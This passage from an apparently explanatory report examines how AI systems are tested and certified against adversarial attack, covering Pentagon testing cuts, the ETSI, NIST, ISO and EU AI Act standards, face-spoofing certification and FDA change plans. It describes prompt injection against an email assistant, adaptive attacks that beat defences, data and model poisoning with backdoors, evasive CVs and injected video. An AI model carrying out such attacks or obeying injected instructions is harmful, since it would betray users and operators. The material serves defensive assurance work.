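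The strategy covers testing under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", where it calls for eliminating "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification", among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees the tests themselves as part of the problem, though "blockers" could also mean whatever holds up the tests. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Federal law requires operational and live fire testing of major weapons, but the list of AI attacks to include in testing comes from a departmental manual, so the board could presumably waive that list.

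A serious argument for this policy is that commercial models improve quickly, and a year-old model may be both less capable and easier to fool than its replacement. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued at an Army conference in October that defenders need the same technology as attackers. The Army's cyber command is moving more gradually than the strategy's language might suggest. Its commander, Christopher Eubank, said that people still check all the agents' work, and that the command gives agents more autonomy as they show they can handle it.

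The 30-day target leaves time for a one-week test like the email assistant's, but not for anything like a nine-month SABER exercise. The 2026 cyber test manual requires testers to assess the risks from recurring software releases, so a new model every few months would mean a lot of repeated work.

I worry more about what the strategy rewards. It directs officials to track how fast systems reach users, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. A model with a hidden weakness can score well on all three until an enemy exploits it. Measuring resistance to attack as well would give programme managers a reason to look for weaknesses earlier.

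Some people in defence think careful assurance and speed are compatible. Jin (2025) proposes that a programme make specific claims about its system and gather evidence for each one, aiming to field AI quickly without overlooking critical risks. This could save time by showing which tests matter, but someone must still run them, and someone independent must judge the evidence.

### Cuts at the test office

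The department had already cut back its test office, its main independent evaluator. In a memo dated 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilian posts and 15 assigned military personnel, and ended all contractor support. The office previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, a defence official told DefenseScoop.

Hegseth's stated reasons for the staff cuts were cost and speed. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year, and that an internal review had found redundant work that affected the department's ability to deploy weapons quickly. This argument has some merit, because the armed services have their own test organisations, and a second office that reviews their plans can add delay without finding anything new.

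Critics replied that the services want their own weapons to succeed, so someone outside them should check the results. According to CNN, Senator Jack Reed warned of a "skeleton crew" and called the decision politically motivated. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could get weapons to troops sooner, but feared losing independent oversight.

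The motive for the cuts is also disputed. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Defense News, 2025) cites several sources who said the cuts were partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a $175 billion missile defence project. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome" and would remove duplicated work.

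The best evidence about the effects comes from an audit published on 30 June 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Lawmakers opposed to the cuts quote it at length in a letter released in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The auditors found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, a steeper drop than the fall from 82 civilian staff, presumably because some posts were vacant. The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. In an earlier count, reported in *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), 94 of 251 programmes left the list. The office lost more than a third of its programmes on either count.

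Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. For about two months they had no access to the central test data, which a contractor had managed. The auditors concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". They also found that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

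These findings concern capacity and risk. The letter doesn't identify a weapon that reached troops with a flaw because of the cuts, though such a flaw might take years to appear. It also doesn't cover AI testing separately. But adversarial machine learning is a narrow speciality, and an official who oversees too many programmes and is unfamiliar with this one is unlikely to notice that a contractor tested only against old attacks.

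Faster routes for buying weapons may also weaken oversight. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route, the middle tier of acquisition, were on the office's list. The auditors raised the concern that the services might be using this route to avoid operational and live fire tests. By 31 July, the department had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, so the public can no longer easily check what earlier tests found.

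In section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties and to fund support from outside research centres. The lawmakers say the audit shows that the department isn't meeting these requirements. The House and Senate committees also wanted both faster adoption of AI and more oversight of it. National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes provisions in their versions of the act for integrating commercial AI, developing governance frameworks and setting up teams to assess and oversee models. Those versions were committee drafts, and a team that assesses models doesn't necessarily have to attack them.

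### The view from Britain and NATO

Recent British and NATO-linked studies focus more on what happens after an attack succeeds. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that military AI introduces no fundamentally new kinds of weakness beyond existing cyber risks. The consequences differ, however, because an alliance that depends on AI to see and decide could lose both abilities at once.

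RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* (September 2026), commissioned by the UK Foreign Office, warns that commanders may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. If an army drone mistakes a bus for a tank, the cause could be a patch that an enemy placed on the roof or bad light, and a government that guesses wrong might retaliate against a country that did nothing. RAND recommends reviews after serious incidents, as well as recovery plans and fallback options.

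Neither study sets out a procedure for accepting a system, but the advice about fallbacks would be easy to include in such a procedure. Before accepting the drone, the army could switch off the drone's vehicle recogniser halfway through an exercise and see whether the unit can still find the enemy. The test takes a day and is useful whether or not anyone works out how to fool the model.

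## What the security standards for AI require

A company that buys an email assistant can turn to a published standard, since it has no military test office to check the product. In Europe the most relevant one is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which ETSI, a standards body based in France, published in December 2025. It applies to AI systems in general, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build purely for research. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

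In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so a company can ignore every recommendation and still claim to meet the standard.

### Phases, principles and roles

The standard has 13 principles, arranged by the phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
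| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

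These principles have 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 are only recommendations. Recommendations are unusually common among the provisions on testing (four of six) and monitoring (three of four), both of which matter for attacks.

Most provisions apply to one or more of three roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator maintains the model or system or deploys it in its own infrastructure. A data custodian controls who may use the data and keeps it intact. One organisation can hold several roles. For the email assistant, the supplier is a developer, the company that buys it is the system operator, and whoever controls access to the mailboxes is a data custodian. If the company adapts the assistant, perhaps by connecting it to the payroll system, it arguably becomes a developer too and takes on more duties.

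The standard also defines end-users, here the employees, and "affected entities". The second group presumably includes customers whose letters are in the mailboxes, but the definition confusingly describes people "not directly affected by AI systems". Only one of the 72 provisions is about helping them, a recommendation to support them during and after an incident.

### The provisions on attacks

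The most important provision, 5.1.2-2, requires developers and operators to design and implement systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which covers both evasion and prompt injection. It doesn't define "withstand", but the word must mean something weaker than stopping every attack, because nobody could do that and a later provision accepts that some risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. Each organisation has to decide whether it means, for example, resisting the likely attacks or limiting the damage from the rest.

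Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that everything they release has been tested "as part of a security assessment process", and 5.2.5-2 requires operators to test again before deployment. Neither requires anyone to attack the model. A developer could scan the surrounding software for known bugs, call that a security assessment, and reasonably argue that it had complied. Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends but does not require that testers be independent and have skills relevant to AI, so the developer's own staff may do the testing.

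The rules on testing after an update are also weaker than they first appear. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. But 5.2.3-3 requires both developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. If a supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, the company could reasonably read this as requiring it to repeat its tests, but the supplier could equally argue that the product is the same as before.

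Provision 5.1.3-1.3 lets operators consider cost when choosing controls, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". Companies need a rule like this, but their risk tolerance normally reflects their own losses. In the earlier example of an eight-week delay, the extra testing was worth its cost only if the company also counted its customers' losses. A company could leave out those losses and still meet the standard.

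The standard gives surprisingly little attention to prompt injection, although its introduction names it as a reason for having the standard. Its examples of attacks that a threat model should address are data poisoning, model inversion (working out sensitive training data from a model's answers) and membership inference. A team that copied this list for the email assistant would miss prompt injection, the most important threat. Provision 5.2.5-4.1 recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system", but a stranger who sends a malicious email is neither an operator nor an end-user.

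### What the email assistant's operator would produce

Suppose the company with 2,000 employees wants to claim that its use of the assistant meets the standard. The table lists the main things it would need and shows where two honest operators could do different amounts of work.

| What the operator needs | Provision | Where two operators could differ |
|---|---|---|
| A documented assessment of the business need, security risks and mitigations | 5.1.2-1 | Whether customers' losses count |
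| Permissions limited to what the assistant's function requires | 5.1.2-6 | Whether its function includes sending mail or only drafting it |
| A threat analysis, revised when settings change | 5.1.3-1 and 5.1.3-1.1 | Whether it covers prompt injection |
| Checks on the supplier | 5.1.2-7 | A questionnaire, or a look at the supplier's attack results |
| Tests before deployment | 5.2.5-2 | An afternoon with old attacks, or three weeks with specialists |
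| Incident and recovery plans that someone has tested | 5.2.2-5 | A discussion in a meeting room, or a drill with a live attack |
| Logs of system and user actions | 5.4.2-1 | Whether they record what the assistant read |
| A warning to employees about threats the supplier can't fix | 5.1.3-2 | A line in the manual, or instructions on what to do |

The permissions rule is probably the most useful item here. A security officer can cite it when asking why the assistant needs to write to people outside the organization, and convenience is a poor reason.

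The testing rule can favor the operator with the less safe system. Suppose one company runs 300 published attacks and none succeeds. Another pays specialists to run an adaptive attack on 80 cases, finds that five succeed, and stops its assistant from sending mail to outsiders without approval. Both companies have tested, and the second has a safer system and knows much more about it, but the first can show customers a report with no successful attacks.

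### Why there is no pass mark

The standard sets no attack budget (the number of attempts and the access that a test attacker gets) and no maximum attack success rate. An assistant against which one in 1,000 attacks succeeds and one against which one in three succeeds could both meet the standard.

Leaving numbers out is reasonable because attack methods change faster than standards do. ETSI's formal approval procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and in October Nasr and colleagues published their adaptive attacks on 12 defences. One of those defences, MELON, stopped every fixed attack in one test but few of the adaptive ones. If the draft had allowed a 5% success rate on a standard set of attacks, MELON would easily have passed. The standard also refers readers to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy for threats, which NIST had replaced nine months before the standard was published.

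AI systems also have uses too varied for a standard to set one acceptable attack success rate. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists some examples from its implementation guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (May 2025), including a hospital chatbot that books appointments, a fraud detector at a mid-sized software company, and a law firm that combines a public model with confidential casework. A success rate of 1% might be tolerable for the hospital chatbot but not for the law firm's system. If a standard named a specific test, developers would also start training their models to pass it.

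The argument against is that a requirement has little value if nobody can fail it. Hall, writing for DSIT, the UK department that helped create the standard, describes its requirements as "clear, testable" in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. Some of them are. For example, the standard requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, for the model components they share, and anyone can check whether they did. But two competent testers could disagree about whether the same assistant "withstands" attack, and the text would give them no way to settle it.

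Common Criteria, an older international system for evaluating security products such as smart cards, suggests that a standard can specify how much attacker effort a product must resist without naming the attacks. It scores an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and evaluators check that a product resists attacks up to a chosen score. A required score would be much less vague than the word "withstand", but the system wouldn't transfer perfectly to AI. Each stronger model reduces the effort that automated attacks need, so someone would have to keep revising the scores.

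ETSI could also make a smaller change by requiring testers to report how many attempts they made, what access they had, whether they adapted their attacks to the defence, and how often they succeeded. The requirement wouldn't go out of date when attacks change, and it would let a customer tell the two companies in the example apart.

### The conformance document

A companion document, TS 104 216, may eventually provide some of this. ETSI describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions, so it could define a word like "withstand" in terms an assessor can check. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (January 2026), techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, described the companion as still in development. For some time after the standard was published, then, organisations had no agreed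 method of showing that they met its requirements.

ETSI has written a similar pair of documents before. Its 2020 standard for consumer devices such as smart speakers and cameras, EN 303 645, has a companion that gives assessors test cases for each provision. Some test cases call for reading the manufacturer's documents, and others for trying out the device. This works well for a rule such as the ban on universal default passwords, since the assessor can set up two cameras and check whether both accept the same default password.

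For the email assistant, an assessor could confirm from documents that the company has a threat model and a test report. But to check whether the assistant withstands attack, the assessor would have to attack it, and someone would have to decide for how long and with what access. If TS 104 216 specifies these limits, it will in effect add what the standard left out. Otherwise, each assessor will choose their own limits, and companies will have a reason to hire the least demanding assessor.

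Even a good companion document would have limited force, because the standard lists that document, TS 104 216, among references that may be useful but "are not required for conformance". A company could therefore claim to meet the requirements without using it.

### From allied guidelines to a European standard

The standard began as advice, which helps to explain its wording. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and partners abroad published guidelines for secure AI development. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. DSIT based a draft code of practice on the guidelines and consulted on it from May to August 2024.

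DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* reports that 80% of consultation respondents endorsed the plan and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The respondents weren't a random sample, and organisations can more easily agree that developers should test their systems than agree on a score their own products might fail. The figures are good evidence that many organisations find the principles acceptable, but little evidence of whether following them stops attacks.

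DSIT published the final code, which was still voluntary, on 31 January 2025, with an implementation guide by John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) sets out the plan to submit both to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI issued its first version in April as technical specification TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes 13 core principles and 72 more detailed ones, and the final standard has the same number of each.

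To turn the specification into a European standard, ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Its definition of end-users still refers to expectations that "the voluntary Code" places on developers, wording left over from when the text was a code. DSIT has promised to update the British code to match the standard, but had recorded no update by May 2026.

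The quick move from guidelines to a standard helped companies by giving them a common list of duties about two years after the first guidelines. But each step, including the one from code to standard, mainly gave the same principles more authority rather than making vague provisions more precise.

### NIST's profile and control overlays

The US has instead added AI to security documents that many organisations already use. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes, such as knowing what equipment you have or being able to recover from an attack. A profile picks out the outcomes that matter most for a particular purpose. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is a draft profile for AI.

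NIST's December 2025 draft profile is broader than ETSI's standard because it covers using AI for defence and stopping attackers who use AI, as well as securing AI systems. Comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held a workshop that month to inform the next version, and participants raised the profile's stability over time as an issue. A profile is a good way for a company to find gaps in its security programme, but it isn't a test procedure, so two companies could report the same outcome after very different amounts of work.

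NIST's control overlays may prove more useful to someone who has to accept or reject a system. NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use, and an overlay adapts those controls to one kind of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for organisations that use generative AI, predictive AI, single agents or groups of agents, and for AI developers. NIST was still developing the overlays when it gave an update at the January workshop.

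Overlays could supply numbers because many controls in the catalogue contain blanks. The control on penetration testing, for instance, requires an organisation to attack its own systems at a frequency it chooses. An overlay for agents could recommend filling that blank with "before each change of model" and add how many attempts the testers should make. NIST could then revise the overlay without rewriting the catalogue. But NIST could also leave the blanks empty, and the email assistant's operator would then be no better off than under ETSI's standard.

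### The two ISO projects

ISO/IEC 27090, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It describes the threats, their consequences across a system's life, and ways to detect and reduce them. In 2025 it reached the draft international standard stage, when national bodies vote on it. It contains recommendations instead of requirements, so it would be more useful to a team writing a threat model than to an assessor.

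The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers measuring the robustness of neural networks and comes closest to the mathematics of evasion. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys the available methods and classifies them as statistical, formal or empirical. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use the formal methods, which rely on proof. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in development in 2025.

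Part 2 requires a team to state exactly what it is trying to prove. For an image classifier, the team might choose a set of pictures and a limit, e, on how far an attacker may change each one, then try to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same. The series doesn't say how large e should be, so a developer who proves stability at e = 1/255 and one who proves it at 8/255 can both follow the method. A customer can at least see that the second result is stronger, whereas ETSI's standard doesn't produce anything as easy to compare.

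The drawback is the usual one with formal verification: it suits small networks, so it is no help with the email assistant.

| Document | Scope | Status | Required tests | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Security of AI systems throughout their life | Published December 2025 | A security assessment before release and tests before deployment, with no method specified | None |
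| Cyber AI Profile | Securing AI, defending with AI and stopping AI-enabled attacks | Preliminary draft December 2025; workshop on it January 2026 | None; it prioritises outcomes | None |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Controls for particular uses of AI | In development in January 2026 | Depends on the controls selected | Could fill blanks in the controls |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats to AI systems and ways to reduce them | Draft international standard in 2025 | None; it is guidance | None |
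| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Part 1 published 2021, part 2 in 2023; part 3 in development in 2025 | Methods for checking a property the user states | None; the user sets the limit |

A company could sensibly use ISO/IEC 27090 to find threats, EN 304 223 to assign duties, and the profile to fit both into its existing security programme. It would still have to set its own pass mark for the assistant, such as sending no message to an outsider in 200 adaptive attack attempts on each of 50 tasks, and defend it to whoever approves the release.

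### Do AI weaknesses fit existing security processes?

These documents also reflect an older disagreement about whether AI needs its own security processes. In July 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on the question with experts from several fields. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*.

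According to the report, AI weaknesses don't neatly fit the usual idea of a vulnerability that a patch can fix. They are hard to predict before training finishes, and if a company retrains its model often, a weakness may disappear before anyone has finished reporting it. Even so, the report made a fairly conservative recommendation, that security staff and AI developers experiment with extending existing processes to cover AI.

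ETSI's public statements put more weight on the differences between AI and traditional software. When it announced the standard in January 2026, ETSI called AI a "distinct cybersecurity challenge that traditional software has not offered" (ETSI, 2026). The standard is closer to the workshop's position. It treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, adds AI to an organisation's existing security training, and has developers and operators assess outside components under their existing software development processes. Most of its provisions, including those on inventories, logs and incident plans, would also suit conventional software such as a payroll program.

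One practical reason to extend existing security processes to AI is that a company already has people who handle vulnerability reports. With a separate AI process, a report about the email assistant could be passed back and forth between two departments. Many attacks also involve both AI and conventional security. The Postmark connector that copied its users' emails was an ordinary supply-chain attack on an AI product, and an AI team looking only for adversarial inputs could have missed it.

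The best argument against using ordinary security processes for AI is that they are designed for weaknesses that can be fixed. If a security team gets a report of a successful prompt injection, it can block that wording and mark the report as resolved while a slightly different email still works. The company's records would then show fewer open vulnerabilities even though an attacker could do as much harm as before.

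The standard requires developers to provide patches "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't. Developers must also tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass this information on to users. Many security departments already keep a register of risks that the business has accepted, each with an owner and a review date. Prompt injection against the email assistant belongs in that register, and it should stay there after the supplier announces a fix.

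## Showing a regulator or certifier that a system is robust

A regulator or certifier needs evidence that a sceptical outsider can check, not just evidence that satisfies the company's own managers. In the European Union, such evidence is mainly required by the AI Act, a 2024 law whose most detailed technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems.

### What Article 15 asks for

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices (Annex I of the Act), or is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing credit. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and adding a human check doesn't change the classification. The email assistant is therefore probably not high-risk, unless its supplier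 markets it for a listed use, such as ranking job applications that arrive by email. The malware filter is probably not high-risk either, because the Act's recitals don't count components used solely for cybersecurity as safety components of critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires covered systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists five things that technical measures must address "where appropriate". The examples here are for a tool that ranks job applicants.

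| Wording in Article 15 | Possible attack on the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false records of successful hires in the training data |
| Model poisoning | A downloaded base model has a backdoor that favours a rare phrase |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant words a CV so that the tool ranks it too high |
| Confidentiality attacks | An outsider queries the tool to learn whose CVs it was trained on |
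| Model flaws | The article gives no definition; perhaps any other weakness in the model |

Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the same paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs. That should cover instructions hidden in a CV. Jailbreaks are less clearly covered, since the attacker is usually an authorised user.

The article treats errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also distinguishes natural changes in the data from adversarial ones. A provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market) needs separate evidence for each. A ranking tool that handles spelling mistakes well may still be easy for a determined applicant to fool.

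Article 15 specifies no attack success rate or number of attempts, and only requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, so a buyer will at least be entitled to ask for a figure.

### From "appropriate" to something checkable

European product law usually fills gaps like this with harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard and reviews the result. If the review is positive, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. A system that follows the published standard gets a legal presumption of conformity, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. An annex to the standard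 shows which clause covers which legal requirement (European Commission's *General FAQ*). Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show by other means that their system is robust enough.

The provider also needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this itself by reviewing its own documents and quality procedures and signing a declaration. Some biometric systems need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government. For Annex I products, existing product law determines who does the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that a high-risk AI component doesn't automatically require an outside assessor. Many providers will therefore assess their own systems, and a vague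 standard would let them do so leniently.

The standard for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 was still a draft in mid-2026. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), or prEN 18282, went out for comment in May, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition, was open for public comment until 15 July. The draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five items in Article 15. It also defines indirect prompt injection and covers adversarial testing, red-teaming, what testers should assume the attacker knows, and when in a system's life to test again. In several ways, this makes it closer to what a tester needs than ETSI's general standard.

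The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. However, its clauses on acceptance criteria, red-teaming and exploitation testing share one page, so it probably leaves the actual numbers to the provider. A provider may also replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another if it documents its reasons. This is sensible, since nobody can formally verify a large language model, but an assessor will have to judge those reasons as well as the test. The draft doesn't cover conventional cybersecurity, so an assessor who relied on it alone could miss a malicious add-on like the Postmark connector.

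Rushing standards adds a further risk. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the comment stage went well, with the comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, they may publish it without fixing gaps that testers found in the draft.

The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management rather than robustness. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October 2026, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A provider could use the standard to show that it has a testing procedure, but would still have to show under Article 15 that the tested system resists attack.

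Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these standards are developed. DIN sells the draft for €149.80 or more, and in November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements, from connected door locks to operating systems. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Union repeated this rule in the Omnibus to make it easier to find.

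The shortcut saves a provider from proving the same thing twice, but an assessor should check what the declaration is based on. Evidence that covers only passwords, encryption and security updates doesn't show that anyone tested the model against poisoning or evasion.

Standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving late. The first came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 were in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets general principles, and later standards will cover particular types of product. Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, reported that ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 of these in August.

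This law may matter more than the AI Act for the email assistant. If the supplier sells the assistant as software that customers install, the law probably covers both the program and the cloud service behind it. It probably does not cover an assistant that runs entirely in the supplier's cloud, with nothing to install.

### The postponement

Article 15 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in Annex I products a year later. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

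The argument for delay is that providers would have had duties without the tools to meet them. The Omnibus attributes higher-than-expected costs to delays in standards and national authorities. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) adds that several countries were behind in designating notified bodies. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that standards help companies turn legal requirements into working procedures.

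The main argument against delay is that people already live with these systems. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* points to their use in workplaces, health, policing and the justice system. It objects that the Commission did no proper impact assessment, and that reopening a law before it applies invites companies to use implementation as a second chance to weaken it. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), from 52 organisations, experts and academics, had opposed any delay a year earlier.

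The case for delaying Article 15 is fairly strong, since a small company can't easily work out on its own what "appropriate" robustness means. But a company doesn't need a harmonised standard to spend a week attacking its product before selling it. The Omnibus could have kept a simple duty to test and report the results while postponing the rest.

The new dates are fixed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan for a further extension, because the law doesn't make the duties depend on the publication of standards. Article 15 will therefore apply even if prEN 18282 is late again.

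The rule for existing products is more worrying, because a provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A ranking tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without complying with Article 15. A significant design change ends the exemption, which gives the provider a reason to patch around a weakness when it should redesign the product. If replacing the underlying model counts as a "significant" change, products built on rented models will lose the exemption quickly.

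### Spoofing tests for face recognition

Face recognition already has a working form of certification against deliberate deception. A phone or bank app that checks a face has to tell a live person from a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 calls these presentation attacks, and defines two error rates for measuring how well a system detects them:

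APCER = fakes of one kind accepted as genuine / fakes of that kind presented

BPCER = genuine users rejected as fakes / genuine presentations

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate. Testers calculate APCER separately for each kind of fake because a combined rate can hide a weakness to one of them. Suppose a system stops all 750 attempts that use photographs or videos but accepts 30 of 150 masks. Its error rate over all 900 attempts is 3.3%, which looks tolerable, but an attacker will use a mask and get in 20% of the time.

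ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test but sets no pass mark, so a claim that a system was tested to it means little unless the buyer knows which scheme's limit applied. In the basic face test (Level 1) run by iBeta, an American laboratory, testers typically present six kinds of cheap fake 150 times each, 900 attempts in total, and mix in 50 genuine presentations for each kind. To pass, the system must reject every fake. Level 2 uses more elaborate fakes, such as realistic masks.

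Other schemes accept some failures. When the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes sign-in without passwords, launched its biometric certification in 2018, it allowed each kind of fake to succeed up to 20% of the time. It has since tightened that limit. FIDO counted a fake as successful only if the system also accepted it as the right person, so its figure isn't directly comparable with iBeta's, but the gap shows how much the choice of scheme can matter.

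If none of 150 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for that kind of fake is still about 2%, and the attempts aren't fully independent because testers reuse the same few masks. Buyers should also ask for the BPCER, because a system can reach an APCER of zero by turning away many real customers. iBeta's public letters have often left the BPCER to the full report.

These tests work mainly because the attacker faces physical limits. He has to hold something in front of a camera, and there are only so many kinds of object he can use, each of which takes time and materials to make. He also can't easily try thousands of small variations, because he has to make each attempt in person and the app can lock him out after a few failures. Success is also easy to define, since the system either accepts the mask or doesn't. Someone attempting a prompt injection doesn't face these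 physical limits, because he can rewrite an email and send it again at almost no cost, though success may still be easy to define.

The tests leave out attacks that bypass the camera, like the one the Chinese tax fraudsters used. A system could pass all 900 attempts and still accept their video. In 2024, CEN published a separate technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing systems against these injection attacks. Such tests will probably become outdated sooner than tests with masks, because an attacker who injects video can use any new video generator as soon as it comes out.

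The AI Act's high-risk list leaves out systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so Article 15 mostly doesn't apply to them. This is odd because these systems have the most developed certification against deception.

### Medical devices and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to deal with AI-enabled devices that change after it clears them. Since 2023, US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the agency a plan for handling vulnerabilities and other evidence of cybersecurity. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a threat model and for penetration test reports that cover the testers' independence and expertise and the scope, duration, methods and findings of the tests. ETSI's standard leaves out most of this.

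The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 also covers threats specific to AI, including data poisoning, model evasion and model theft. Like Article 15 of the EU AI Act, it sets no maximum attack success rate. But an FDA reviewer usually reads the evidence before the device goes on sale and can ask for more, whereas most Annex III providers in Europe will assess their own evidence.

The FDA handles later changes through a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with the original application. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still require a new application.

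For example, the maker of a program that looks for lung tumours in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. Under the plan, the maker could release a new version only if it found at least 95% of the tumours in a sealed test set and did no worse than the old version against a fixed budget of adaptive attacks. A version that found 96% of the tumours but was easier to fool than the old one would not be released.

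The AI Act has a narrower version of this idea. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't trigger another assessment.

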